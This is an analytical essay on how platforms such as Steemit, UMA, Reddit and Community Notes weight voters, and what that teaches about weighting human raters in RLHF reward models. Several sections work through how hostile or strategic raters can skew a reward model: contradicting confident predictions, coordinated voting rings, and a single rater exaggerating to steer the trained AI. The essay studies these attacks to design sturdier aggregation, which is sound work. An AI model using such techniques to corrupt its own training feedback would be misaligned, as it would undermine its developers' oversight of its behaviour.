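# Lessons from Token-Weighted and Crowd Curation Platforms for Weighting Human Feedback to AI

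## How platforms and reward models turn many judgments into one score

Crowd curation is the ranking of posts, notes or other items by their readers' votes. Reddit works this way, and so do the blockchain-based blogging site Steemit and Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter). Developers of AI models do something similar when they ask people which of two answers is better and train the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. In both cases, a formula turns many people's judgments into one number per item. That number helps determine which items appear at the top of the page, who gets paid in cryptocurrency, or how a model used by millions of people will behave.

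Whoever writes the formula also decides, on purpose or not, how much each person's judgment counts. This amount is the person's rater weight. A rater is anyone whose vote, rating or comparison enters the score, such as a Reddit user, a token holder or a paid annotator. Platforms have dealt with people trying to cheat their formulas for about two decades, and they have published far more about those formulas than AI developers have about theirs.

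### From comparisons to a reward

On the AI side, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, the developer collects preference data, which record which of two or more outputs a rater judged better, and uses these data to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Third, the developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores. Raters usually see a prompt with two answers and pick one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but most developers discard the strength before training and keep only which answer the rater preferred.

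The fit rests on a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons.

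That average is taken over comparisons, not raters, so a person who supplies a thousand comparisons counts a thousand times. Suppose raters compare outputs A and B a total of N times and A wins k times. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives σ(r(A) − r(B)) = k/N, so the fitted probability that A beats B is the share of comparisons A won. That share is a weighted average over raters, Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of rater i's comparisons in which they chose A and wᵢ is the fraction of all comparisons that came from rater i.

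Suppose one rater supplies 80 of 100 comparisons and always picks A, while twenty others supply one each and all pick B. The fitted score for A is higher than B's by ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.4, although twenty of the twenty-one people preferred B. If each person had counted once, B would have led by 3.0. The effective number of raters, a convenient measure of this concentration, is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1 / (0.8² + 20 × 0.01²), or about 1.6, so the weight is as concentrated as if fewer than two people had rated equally.

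In real preference data, most pairs get only one judgment, and the reward model generalises from each prompt to others like it. A prolific rater's taste can therefore affect scores on prompts that rater never saw. Each comparison moves the reward model in proportion to 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. A judgment that the model already predicts hardly changes it, while one that contradicts a confident prediction changes it most, so a hostile rater can have a large effect by contradicting such predictions.

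*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of its early assistant, reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers treated every comparison as binary and of equal weight. If those 20 had split their share evenly and a vast crowd had split the rest, the effective number of raters would have been about 31, and any unevenness would lower it. OpenAI's pool for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was of similar size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists about 40 labellers by name in its acknowledgements.

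Developers did notice the same problem with prompts. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and OpenAI divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs so that the longer rankings would not dominate, as Lambert describes. Raters could get the same treatment with one extra factor:

Loss = −Σᵢ vᵢ Σⱼ log σ(r(chosenᵢⱼ) − r(rejectedᵢⱼ))

Here i runs over raters and j over the comparisons that rater i made. Developers usually set every vᵢ to 1. Setting vᵢ to 1 divided by the number of comparisons that rater made gives each person an equal say, and a developer who trusts some raters more can raise their vᵢ. Other methods estimate reliability from the data. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) drops the assumption that all comparisons are equally reliable, and *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) learns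 the rewards and each worker's reliability together.

So a developer who never adjusts the weights has still chosen a weighting. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that fitting one reward model to the choices of people who disagree already aggregates their preferences, in an opaque or flawed way. They draw on social choice theory, the study of voting rules. Under anonymity, a standard requirement in that field, swapping two voters' ballots must not change the result. Any unequal weighting violates this requirement. They leave open whether violating it is wrong for AI, where some raters may know more than others or may merely be copying other raters.

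### Three ways of weighting raters on platforms

Steemit, which opened in 2016, weights raters by stake, the tokens they hold or lock up. Its blockchain, Steem, creates new cryptocurrency and divides it among authors and voters according to the votes. *Steem* (Larimer, Scott and colleagues, 2016), the project's white paper, called the rule "one-STEEM, one-vote". Only locked tokens counted, and holders could unlock them only in weekly instalments over two years. The reasoning was that people who cannot sell quickly will vote for whatever keeps the currency valuable.

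UMA uses token-weighted voting to settle disputed questions, including how bets on the prediction market Polymarket should pay out. Token holders submit hidden votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24. UMA sets no minimum stake, and each voter's influence is proportional to their stake. Under the launch rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the documentation of a voting system that dates from 2023, voters lose 0.1% of their stake for each wrong or missed vote, a penalty known as slashing, and the voters who were right share the proceeds. A vote counts as wrong if it differs from the majority's. OpenZeppelin (2022), a security firm that audited the code, described the mechanism as a transfer from minority voters and absentees to the majority.

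Reddit gives each account one vote, up or down, on each post or comment. It also gives each user a reputation score called karma, which is the total upvotes minus downvotes on their contributions. Karma does not give a user's votes more weight, though some communities require a minimum karma score before an account can post.

Community Notes scores notes by agreement across viewpoints, an approach called bridging. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and an algorithm infers from past ratings which people tend to disagree. A note needs support from both sides, so a few dozen ratings from opposed camps can help it more than hundreds from one camp.

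### Four ways for the score to go wrong

Plutocracy is control of the combined score by the few raters with the most stake. Larimer and colleagues, who designed Steem, wrote that one large holder could have as much influence as 100 or even 1,000 small ones. They relied on the holder's fear of devaluing the currency, and on negative votes from everyone else, to limit this power. Annotators hold no tokens, but when 20 people supply most of the comparisons in a pool, their labour gives them a similar concentration of influence.

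Collusion means that raters coordinate their votes, by agreement or for payment, instead of judging independently. Steem's original payout rule rewarded collusion, although it was meant to stop people from voting only for themselves. Under the rule, a post's claim on the reward pool grew with the square of its votes. If a hundred holders with equal stakes each vote for their own post, each post has a claim of 1, for a total of 100. If they all vote for one post and share the proceeds, their claim is 10,000. The white paper acknowledges that the rule creates this incentive. It also classifies a single big buyer as collusion, which is confusing because such a buyer needs nobody's cooperation.

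A system that gives each account one vote is vulnerable to Sybil accounts, which are many accounts that one person or program runs to gain extra weight. Larimer and colleagues pointed out that people were already manipulating Reddit, Facebook and Twitter when all they could gain was web traffic or censorship. Weighting votes by stake removes the problem because a holder who splits tokens among ten accounts also splits the influence, but it creates a risk of plutocracy. Conitzer and colleagues list false-name-proofness among the properties that may matter for AI feedback. It means that nobody benefits from taking part several times under different names.

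Rater incentives are distorted when a rater does best by reporting something other than an honest, careful judgment. The everyday case is carelessness, because an annotator who earns the same for careful and careless labels has little reason to make the effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models carelessness with a commitment level θ that multiplies the score difference, so the probability of choosing A becomes σ(θ(r(A) − r(B))). At θ = 1 the annotator follows the ordinary choice model, and at θ = 0 the label is a coin toss.

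Raters who care about the result may exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people scoring an answer from 0 to 10. Two think it deserves a 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3, so honest scores average 5. If the third person reports 0 instead, the average drops to 4, closer to what that person wanted. The median stays at 6 whatever the third person reports, and in this setting it is strategyproof, meaning that no rater gains by misreporting. Slashing can also distort votes, because a voter who loses money for being in the minority has reason to guess what others will say.

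### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The parts of the two systems line up fairly well.

| Curation platform | AI feedback |
|---|---|
| Voter | Annotator, or a user who clicks a thumbs-up |
| Post or note | AI output |
| Vote or rating | Choice between outputs |
| Weight from stake, account or viewpoint | Number of comparisons supplied, times any weight the developer sets |
| Payout or visibility | Training signal |
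| Account check | Annotator recruitment |

Whether a lesson transfers depends on several differences that the table doesn't show. Anyone can open a Reddit account or buy a token, whereas AI developers mostly recruit their raters. Anthropic invited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, spot-checked their writing and banned a few. A recruiter who knows the workers can keep out most sybil accounts. But some AI feedback comes from open pools too. Lambert describes chat applications that collect thumbs up and down, or show two answers side by side, during ordinary use. These are much closer to Reddit.

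The rules are more visible on the platforms than in reward modeling. Steem and UMA published their formulas, so an attacker could calculate the return on an attack beforehand. Lambert describes collecting preference data well as one of the most opaque parts of building a model. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes strategic rating harder, but they compare relying on it to computer security through obscurity.

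Platform users also choose what to vote on, so a coordinated group can put all its weight on one post. Annotators who rate whatever pair comes up next can't choose a target this way. Assigning pairs also lets developers give the same pair to several people and see where they disagree, though developers often don't do this. Anthropic used a hybrid in which workers picked their own topics, wrote the prompts and then judged the answers, which gave them a good deal of influence over the feedback.

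UMA's voters mostly decide whether something happened, so penalising them for being wrong makes sense in principle. Even so, a dispute can be entirely about wording. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket bet on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Judgments of AI outputs depend more on taste. Anthropic let its crowdworkers define "helpful" and "harmful" largely by their own intuition, and its researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from honest differences of opinion, and a rule that penalises the minority punishes both.

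The last difference is whether raters gain from the outcome. A Steemit voter can direct money to a friend or to themselves. A hired annotator earns the same hourly wage or per-task fee whichever answer wins, so bribery and vote-trading are less of a risk, and haste is the more likely problem. This protection fails once a rater cares what the model will do, as a political activist or a competitor might.

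### What the evidence can settle

A formal model can be used to prove what follows from its assumptions, for example that no rater can profit by lying under a given rule, but the proof doesn't show how many real raters fit those assumptions. Records of deployed platforms show what people did with real money at stake, but they lack a comparison group. A blockchain ledger also lists accounts rather than people, so two friends trading votes can look the same as one person with two accounts.

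Randomised experiments, such as giving an extra upvote to randomly chosen posts, isolate a cause, but they usually test one small intervention on one site. In a simulated attack, researchers add hostile raters to a set of real or invented ratings and run the scoring algorithm on it. This shows what an attacker could achieve, but not whether anyone has tried.

In direct tests on AI feedback data, researchers corrupt or reweight preference data, train a reward model on them and measure what changes. These tests should count most in judging which lessons carry over from platforms, because they don't rely on an analogy. However, they are limited by the supply of data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them, so outsiders must test on older or smaller datasets, or on simulated raters.

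## Formal models of weighting votes by stake

The usual argument for weighting votes by stake is that people with more money in a system will take more care over its decisions. *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing* (Tsoukalas and Falk, 2020) models this argument mathematically and concludes that it is only partly right. Most of the paper's results apply to any system that averages judgments with unequal weights, whether or not the weights come from tokens.

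### A model of token-weighted voting

In the model, a platform wants to estimate the quality q of an item, such as a post or a product. Everyone starts with the same rough expectation, a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_q². Each voter then forms a private impression of the item, called a signal:

sᵢ = q + εᵢ

The error εᵢ has mean zero and variance σᵢ², and the voters' errors are independent. A well-informed voter has a small error variance. The precision of a signal is one divided by its error variance, so an error variance of 0.25 gives a precision of 4.

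Each voter reports a number xᵢ. The platform averages the reports, using each voter's share of all tokens, wᵢ, as the weight:

q̂ = Σ wᵢxᵢ

The tokens gain value as q̂ gets closer to q, and voter i receives a fraction wᵢ of the gain. Overestimates lower the tokens' value as much as underestimates do. Every voter in the model therefore wants an accurate estimate, regardless of which item wins, and large holders want it most. This is about as favourable a setting as token weighting could have.

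Some voters are truthful, which here means that they report their own best guess and ignore everyone else. The best guess lies between the shared expectation and the signal:

xᵢ = βᵢsᵢ + (1 − βᵢ)μ, where βᵢ = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σᵢ²)

Strategic voters instead choose the report that will make the platform's average most accurate, taking into account the weights and what the others will do.

### What truthful voters lose

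Truthful voters lose some accuracy even if they all hold the same number of tokens, because each of them adjusts their own signal towards the shared expectation before voting. Suppose the shared expectation is 5, the true quality is 7, and signals are as uncertain as the expectation, so that β is one half. Each voter then reports a value halfway between 5 and their own signal. In a very large crowd, the average vote will be close to 6, although the average signal will be close to 7. Tsoukalas and Falk point out that adding more voters does not remove this error, whether votes are weighted by tokens or equally.

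Token weights add a loss of their own when they don't match what voters know. To see it separately, suppose voters have no useful prior expectation (σ_q² is extremely large), so truthful voters simply report their signals. The variance of the platform's error is then

V = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²

The weights that minimise V are proportional to precision, and they give V = 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²). The table shows two invented cases with three voters each. The largest holder has the worst information in the first case and the best in the second.

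| Error variances | Weighting | Weights | V | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | Tokens | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.58 | 1.5 |
| 4, 1, 1 | Equal | 1/3 each | 0.67 | 3 |
| 4, 1, 1 | Precision | 1/9, 4/9, 4/9 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 0.25, 1, 1 | Tokens | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.170 | 2.3 |
| 0.25, 1, 1 | Equal | 1/3 each | 0.250 | 3 |
| 0.25, 1, 1 | Precision | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.167 | 2 |

In the first case, token weighting has almost four times the error variance of equal weighting. Asking one small holder and ignoring the other two voters would be better, with a variance of 1. In the second case, token weighting beats equal weighting and is almost as good as the best possible weighting.

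The effective number of raters, shown in the last column, tracks accuracy exactly only when all voters are equally precise. In the second case, the best weights have the lowest effective number because they rely heavily on the person who knows most. If all voters have the same error variance σ², then V is σ² divided by the effective number, so any inequality of weights makes the estimate worse. Tsoukalas and Falk prove that in their full model, too, equal weights are never worse than token weights when voters are equally precise, and that the advantage of equal weights grows as holdings become more unequal.

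The larger a holder's share of the tokens, the better informed the holder must be to justify the extra weight. If one holder has 60% of the tokens and two others have 20% each, and the two smaller holders each have an error variance of 1, token weighting beats equal weighting only if the large holder's error variance is below about 0.57, or at least 1.75 times as precise as the others. With 80% of the tokens, the large holder must be at least 2.6 times as precise.

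Tsoukalas and Falk ran a similar comparison with two voters, whose error variances were 1 and 2.25. Token weighting did better than equal weighting when the better-informed voter held between 50% and about 88% of the tokens. Above that, it gave this voter too much weight. If every division of tokens between the two is equally likely, token weighting does better about 40% of the time, and its gains are usually smaller than its losses. On average, variance exceeded the lowest achievable value by about 0.15 under token weights and 0.10 under equal weights. In their simulations with 20 voters, token weighting again did worse on average, and increasingly so as holdings became more unequal.

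The 40% figure depends a lot on how token holdings were assigned in the model. They were drawn at random, regardless of who was well informed, so the better-informed voter was the smaller holder half the time. Token weighting will do better than this if people with expertise tend to buy more tokens, but it could do worse if early buyers and wealthy investors hold most of them. The model doesn't show which is true of a real platform.

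### How strategic voters undo the weights

When all voters are strategic, they can reach the best achievable accuracy under almost any weights by misreporting their signals. In the model's equilibrium, voter i reports a value that differs from the shared expectation by αᵢ times the difference between the voter's signal and that expectation. αᵢ is larger for voters with fewer tokens, so the voter's weight times this multiple, wᵢαᵢ, equals the signal's optimal weight.

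In the first case in the table, suppose the voters use 5 as a common reference point. The large holder has a signal of 3, and the two small holders each have a signal of 6. Truthful reports would give a token-weighted average of 3.6. If the holders vote strategically, each small holder multiplies their difference from 5 by 4.44 and reports 9.44. The large holder knows their signal is poor, so they multiply their difference by 0.14 and report 4.72. The token-weighted average is then 0.8 × 4.72 + 0.2 × 9.44, or about 5.67, which is the precision-weighted average of the three signals.

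This dishonesty is unusual because everyone exaggerates or understates to help reach the right answer. Tsoukalas and Falk warn that it could still do harm where individual ratings are public, since readers would see many extreme scores that don't reflect what anyone believes. The strategy also requires voters to know everyone's precision and to have a wide enough scale. A small holder with a signal of 8 would have to report about 18, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 10.

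A single truthful voter generally prevents the others from fully correcting the weights, because their reports can change the influence of their own signals but not that of the truthful voter's signal. In the same example, suppose one small holder, with a weight of 0.1, reports truthfully while the other two voters are strategic. The lowest variance they can achieve is 0.66, compared with 0.44 if all three were strategic. If the large holder is the truthful one, the two small holders cannot reduce the variance below 2.58.

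According to the published result, one truthful voter always leaves some loss. However, the paper's formula allows an exception when the truthful voter's tokens give that voter's signal exactly the right weight. In the example, a small holder would need 4/9 of the tokens for this to happen. This is unlikely, but it shows that the loss comes from a wrong weight that nobody can correct, and that honesty does no harm when the weights are right.

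In an appendix, Tsoukalas and Falk show that a platform can also recover the best achievable accuracy from truthful votes by correcting the weights itself. To do this, it must know which voters are truthful and how much each of them relies on their signal, and it must share their prior expectation. Tsoukalas and Falk doubt that blockchain platforms would do this, because having a central authority set everyone's weight defeats the purpose of decentralisation. That objection doesn't apply to an AI developer, who can already set any rater's weight in the training loss.

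### Effort

Tsoukalas and Falk tested another claim made by supporters of token weighting, that it makes voters work harder. They added an earlier stage to the model, in which voters can put in effort to make their signals more precise. Large holders put in more effort because they own more of the tokens that an accurate estimate makes valuable. They would work just as hard if the platform counted all votes equally and token ownership stayed the same.

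Every voter also puts in less effort than would be best for the group. A voter with 10% of the tokens receives only 10% of the benefit from their own effort in studying an item. A central planner would count the whole benefit and ask every voter for more effort.

If all voters start with equal precision, the platform does best when they hold equal numbers of tokens. If their precision differs, it does better when the well-informed hold more. In a version of the model with a particular cost function and no useful prior, the best holdings are proportional to the cube of each voter's initial precision, so someone twice as precise should hold eight times as many tokens. This result concerns who should profit from accuracy, and is not a reason to give those people more votes.

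The finding that vote weights don't affect effort rests only on an analysis of strategic voters, who cancel out the weights anyway. Tsoukalas and Falk, who derived it, expect their main conclusions to extend to mixed groups. However, a truthful voter adds wᵢ² divided by precision to the error variance (again with no useful prior), so the same gain in precision reduces the error by only 1/64 as much at a weight of 0.1 as at a weight of 0.8. A truthful voter who understands this has a reason to work harder when their weight is larger.

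Some platforms instead reward winning voters with the losing side's stakes. *Token-Curated Registry with Citation Graph* (Ito and Tanaka, 2019) examines this scheme in registries where token holders vote to accept or reject items for a list. If 100 voters stake one token each and 75 are on the winning side, each winner gains a third of a token. A voter with a 75% chance of winning therefore has an expected return of zero (0.75 × 1/3 − 0.25 × 1), or a negative return after counting the time spent reading the item. Anyone with enough tokens can also vote on any item, regardless of expertise. Ito and Tanaka propose choosing reviewers through citations and paying them by peer prediction, which rewards reports according to how they relate to other people's.

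### Splitting and pooling

If large holders have too much influence, an obvious fix is to let weight grow more slowly than stake. For example, if weight were the square root of the number of tokens, a holder with 100 tokens would have 10 times the weight of someone with one token, instead of 100 times.

Square-root weighting works only if people can't open extra accounts. A holder with 100 tokens in one account has a weight of 10, but can raise the total to 100 by putting one token into each of 100 accounts. In general, dividing a stake equally among k accounts multiplies its weight by √k.

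If weight grows faster than stake, people gain by pooling their stakes instead, much as Steem's original payout rule rewarded people for combining their votes. For example, if weight is the square of stake and 100 people hold one token each, ten of them can raise their share of the total weight from 10% to about 53% by pooling their tokens in one account.

Only a rule that weights votes in proportion to stake gives voters no reason to split tokens across accounts or pool them in one account. Suppose tokens come in whole units, and let f(s) be the weight of an account with s tokens. If splitting and pooling never change the total weight, an account with s tokens must weigh the same as s accounts with one token each, so f(s) = s × f(1).

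Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved a more general version for the rewards that blockchains pay miners for computing power. They considered rules that treat all accounts alike, always pay out the full reward and never charge miners. Among these, only the proportional rule ensures that no miner gains by splitting into several accounts and no group gains by merging into one. The proof assumes that miners care only about their average reward. Miners who dislike risk will pool to smooth their income, even under the proportional rule, if the reward goes to one winner by lottery. Chen and colleagues show that paying each miner a fixed fraction of the reward removes this motive.

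A platform that sees only anonymous accounts and their stakes can't reduce the influence of large holders without giving them a reason to split their tokens across several accounts.

In quadratic voting, voters spend credits on the options they care about, and n votes for one option cost n² credits, so 100 credits buy 10 votes. This is meant to let people express strong preferences while making it expensive to dominate. MEDLab's *Quadratic voting*, a short guide, dates the method to a 2012 proposal by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl and notes that some versions give everyone the same number of credits to limit the power of wealth.

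*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) points out that Lalley and Weyl assumed authenticated, unique participants. On a blockchain, an attacker working alone can write a program that divides tokens among thousands of accounts. Anyone who splits their tokens enough regains voting power roughly proportional to their stake. People who don't split are worse off than under plain token voting.

Suppose 100 honest voters each keep 100 tokens in one account. Under a square-root rule, they have 1,000 votes in total. An attacker can match this with 1,000 accounts holding one token each, using a tenth of the honest voters' capital. If accounts can hold a hundredth of a token, each one has a tenth of a vote, and the attacker needs 10,000 accounts but only 100 tokens. A fee or minimum deposit for each account would limit the attack, but it would also burden honest people with little money.

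The usual solution is to verify identity. Gitcoin's *quadratic voting*, a guide to the method, lists government ID, "passport" scores, proof-of-personhood systems and membership rolls as ways to do this. Once each person can have only one account, a rule can reduce the weight of large stakes without rewarding people for splitting their stake across accounts. Verification still can't stop someone from paying real people to vote as instructed.

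A platform could also discount voters whose votes are correlated. The argument for proportional weights applies to rules that use only stakes. A rule that also uses voting records can treat accounts that always vote together as closer to one voter. If k voters have errors with equal variance and each pair of errors has correlation r, the average of their votes is as precise as that of k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent voters. A hundred accounts are equivalent to one independent voter if the correlation is 1, and to about nine if it is 0.1. However, the platform can observe only votes, not errors, and votes can also agree because the voters are all correct. An attacker could also make accounts disagree on unimportant items so that they seem independent.

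Even with honest identities, quadratic voting may be a poor way to pool information. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (2025) compares it with linear voting, where every vote costs the same. Quadratic voting combines preferences best when voters have complete information. Under uncertainty, it can do worse than linear voting because the rising price of each extra vote discourages well-informed voters from using what they know. The paper concludes that the best rule depends on how both stakes and information are distributed. Quadratic voting is therefore better suited to deciding what a group wants than to finding which of two answers is correct.

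### A model of Steemit

Unlike Tsoukalas and Falk's voters, who judge one item at a time, Steemit's users must sort a long list, and they mostly see what is already near the top. *A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2018) models this process. Each user likes each post to a degree between 0 and 1, and a post's quality is the sum of these numbers over all users. Users take turns looking at the top few posts on the list and voting for the one they like most among those they haven't voted on yet. The strength of the vote matches how much they like the post. The system multiplies this strength by the user's stake and reorders the list.

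Steemit also limits how fast people can vote at full strength. A full vote uses about 2% of a user's "voting power", which takes about 2.4 hours to recover. Voting on a post closes after seven days, which is enough time for a user to cast about 70 full-strength votes.

Kiayias and colleagues proved that the list ends up in exactly the right order if all users are honest, all hold equal stakes, and there are no more than 70 posts. If stakes are unequal or there are more than 70 posts, even the top post is wrong for some lists. For example, suppose one user has three tokens and another has one. The richer user rates post X 1 and post Y 1/3, and the poorer user rates X 0 and Y 1. Y has more total support, 1.33 to 1, but X wins the token-weighted vote by 3 to 2.

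The result about unequal stakes follows largely from the definition of quality, which counts every user equally, so any unequal weighting will misrank some list. Tsoukalas and Falk instead assume an objective quality that some voters judge more accurately than others, and by that standard unequal weights can help. The 70-post limit is more informative because it shows that a rule meant to ration votes can damage the ranking even when users are honest and have equal stakes. In a simulation with 300 such users and 100 posts, only the top three posts ended up in the right order.

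Kiayias and colleagues then simulated a voting ring. They started with 100 honest users and 100 posts, including one at the bottom that nobody liked, and added between 1 and 100 selfish users who voted only for that post. The ring could move the post up a long way, and beyond a certain size, a few more members greatly damaged the ranking.

There is a threshold because almost all the posts get similar scores. Honest users like an average post at about 0.5, so 100 of them give it a score of about 50, and almost all the posts will score between 43 and 57. If ring members vote at full strength, 30 of them leave the bad post near the bottom and 60 take it to the top. The ring needs fewer members than there are honest users because honest users moderate their votes.

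Each selfish account in this simulation had the same stake as an honest one, and an account with no tokens would have added nothing to the score. The simulation therefore tests the effect of collusion, or of one rich user, more than that of cheap fake accounts. Kiayias and colleagues also don't model posts arriving over time, selfish users adapting, or users weighing the rewards of voting against its costs.

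### Which assumptions fit paid annotators

The results about strategic voters don't fit annotators well. Hired annotators don't profit from a more accurate model, so they have no financial reason to correct the developer's weights by misreporting. They also wouldn't know how, because they rarely know who else is rating or how good the others are. Someone who must pick A or B can't exaggerate to make up for a low weight, and Tsoukalas and Falk acknowledge that their model doesn't cover such two-way votes. Careful annotators are closer to the truthful voters, who don't change their reports to make up for a bad weight, so the weight goes uncorrected.

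The splitting problem is also milder for hired annotators. A developer who knows their identities can reduce the weight of the most prolific ones without worrying much that they will open new accounts, unless a contractor's workers share logins. Developers don't have this protection with open pools of chatbot users.

The assumption of independent errors is more doubtful. Annotators who follow the same instructions, or who come from the same country and profession, may make the same mistakes. No weighted average can remove an error that everyone shares. The model also assumes that there is one true quality, which is reasonable when the question is whether a program runs or a date is correct. But when people disagree because they want different things from an AI system, weighting by precision treats an unusual taste as noise and gives it less influence. Since the model has only one item, it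 also gives each voter a single level of precision, although a person's precision may differ between judging code and judging poetry.

Each token holder in the model has one signal, however many tokens they own, but an annotator who does 80 comparisons makes 80 separate judgments. Counting every comparison equally may therefore not be a mistake. Suppose each of an annotator's judgments contains the same personal bias, with variance b, plus independent noise with variance c. The average of n judgments then has error variance b + c/n, so its best weight is proportional to 1 / (b + c/n).

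If there is no personal bias, each person's weight should be proportional to n, which means counting every comparison equally. If all the error is personal bias, every person should count equally. With b = 0.1 and c = 1, someone who did 80 comparisons should count about ten times as much as someone who did one. If 20 other people did one comparison each, the prolific annotator should get about 33% of the total weight, compared with 80% when every comparison counts equally and 5% when every person does. To find out how much of the error is personal bias, developers need several people to judge the same pairs.

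## Formal models of paying, bribing and misreporting

The voters in Tsoukalas and Falk's model all want an accurate estimate. Other formal models cover raters who want a particular result or mainly want to be paid.

### Raters who want a particular result

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards lying. If a rule uses voters' rankings to pick one winner from three or more options, any of which can win, then a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. The only exception is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

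The theorem doesn't cover a choice between two options, since someone who prefers A to B can only hurt A by voting for B. Annotators usually compare two answers at a time, but they can still have a reason to lie, because a reward model combines many comparisons into one scale and a false answer about one pair can change the order of another.

Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard versions of RLHF implicitly use the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. Suppose three raters each compare all six pairs among the answers A, B, C and D. Two of them rank the answers B, A, C, D, and the third ranks them A, B, C, D. B wins 8 comparisons and A wins 7, so B gets the highest score. If the third rater falsely says that B is worse than both C and D, B wins only 6 comparisons and A comes first, even though two of the three raters still say B is better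 than A.

One way around the theorem is to assume that raters have only certain kinds of preferences. In Conitzer and colleagues' example of scores of 6, 6 and 3, exaggerating moves the mean but not the median, because a score affects the median only by being above or below it. A rater who wants a score below the median can move the median only by reporting a number above it, which pushes the result further from what they want.

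This works if each rater's only goal is to bring the median close to their own score. But developers use scores to decide which answers an AI should give, and a rater may care more about which answer wins. Suppose a rater honestly gives answer X a 7 and answer Y an 8. The other two raters give X a 5 and a 9, and Y a 6 and a 4. X wins, with a median of 7 to Y's 6. If the first rater gives X a 0 instead, X's median falls to 5 and Y wins.

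A weighted median is just as resistant to exaggeration if the developer fixes the weights beforehand. But a rater with more than half the total weight alone decides the median.

### What one strategic rater can do to RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who try to steer the finished AI. In its model, a rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and the developer wants an AI that gives raters the highest average reward. Raters choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, but they can choose as if they had tastes other than their own.

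They examine two existing methods for raters who disagree. One maximises the raters' average reward, and the other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the reward of the worst-off rater. Raters can manipulate both methods. In an example for the first method, answers are scored on brevity and warmth. One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features, while answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The total reward is 1 for A and 3/4 for B, so the developer picks A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, with a weight of −1, the two warmth weights cancel. The totals become 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B, and the first rater gets the shorter answer.

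A rater who lies about their preferences can harm the others far more than they benefit themselves. In a simplified version of the paper's worst case, ten raters care only about accuracy and an eleventh cares only about mentions of a favourite band, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 1 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Answer B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on the band and 1 on emoji, which nobody cares about. If everyone reports honestly, A wins by 10 to 0.01. If the eleventh rater claims to care only about emoji, with a weight of 11, B wins by 11 to 10, and the liar gains 0.01 while the others lose 10 in total.

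Raters who only choose between answers can't state a weight of 11, but they can imply one by choosing consistently. When one answer is better by one unit, a rater with a weight of 1 chooses it about 73% of the time, and a rater with a weight of 11 chooses it almost every time. The liar therefore only has to pick the answer with more emoji every time. Honest raters are less consistent, so their preferences seem weaker.

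This attack works because the developer fits a reward function for each rater and then averages them. If the developer instead pooled everyone's direct comparisons of A and B, with equal numbers from each rater, A would still win about 66% of them even if the liar always chose B. Pooling limits each rater's influence to their share of the comparisons.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof RLHF method achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible average reward in some situations, even with unlimited data. The proof turns a voting problem into an RLHF problem so that Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem applies. Suppose one of ten raters is a dictator who slightly prefers X to Y, while the other nine strongly prefer Y and get almost nothing from X. The dictator's choice gives a total reward of about 1, when Y would have given almost 10.

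### A repair based on the median

To get past this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a developer can adjust each feature of the AI's behaviour independently. Their algorithm fits a reward function for each rater, with a margin of error, and takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature. It then chooses the AI that does best when the medians are as unfavourable as the margins allow.

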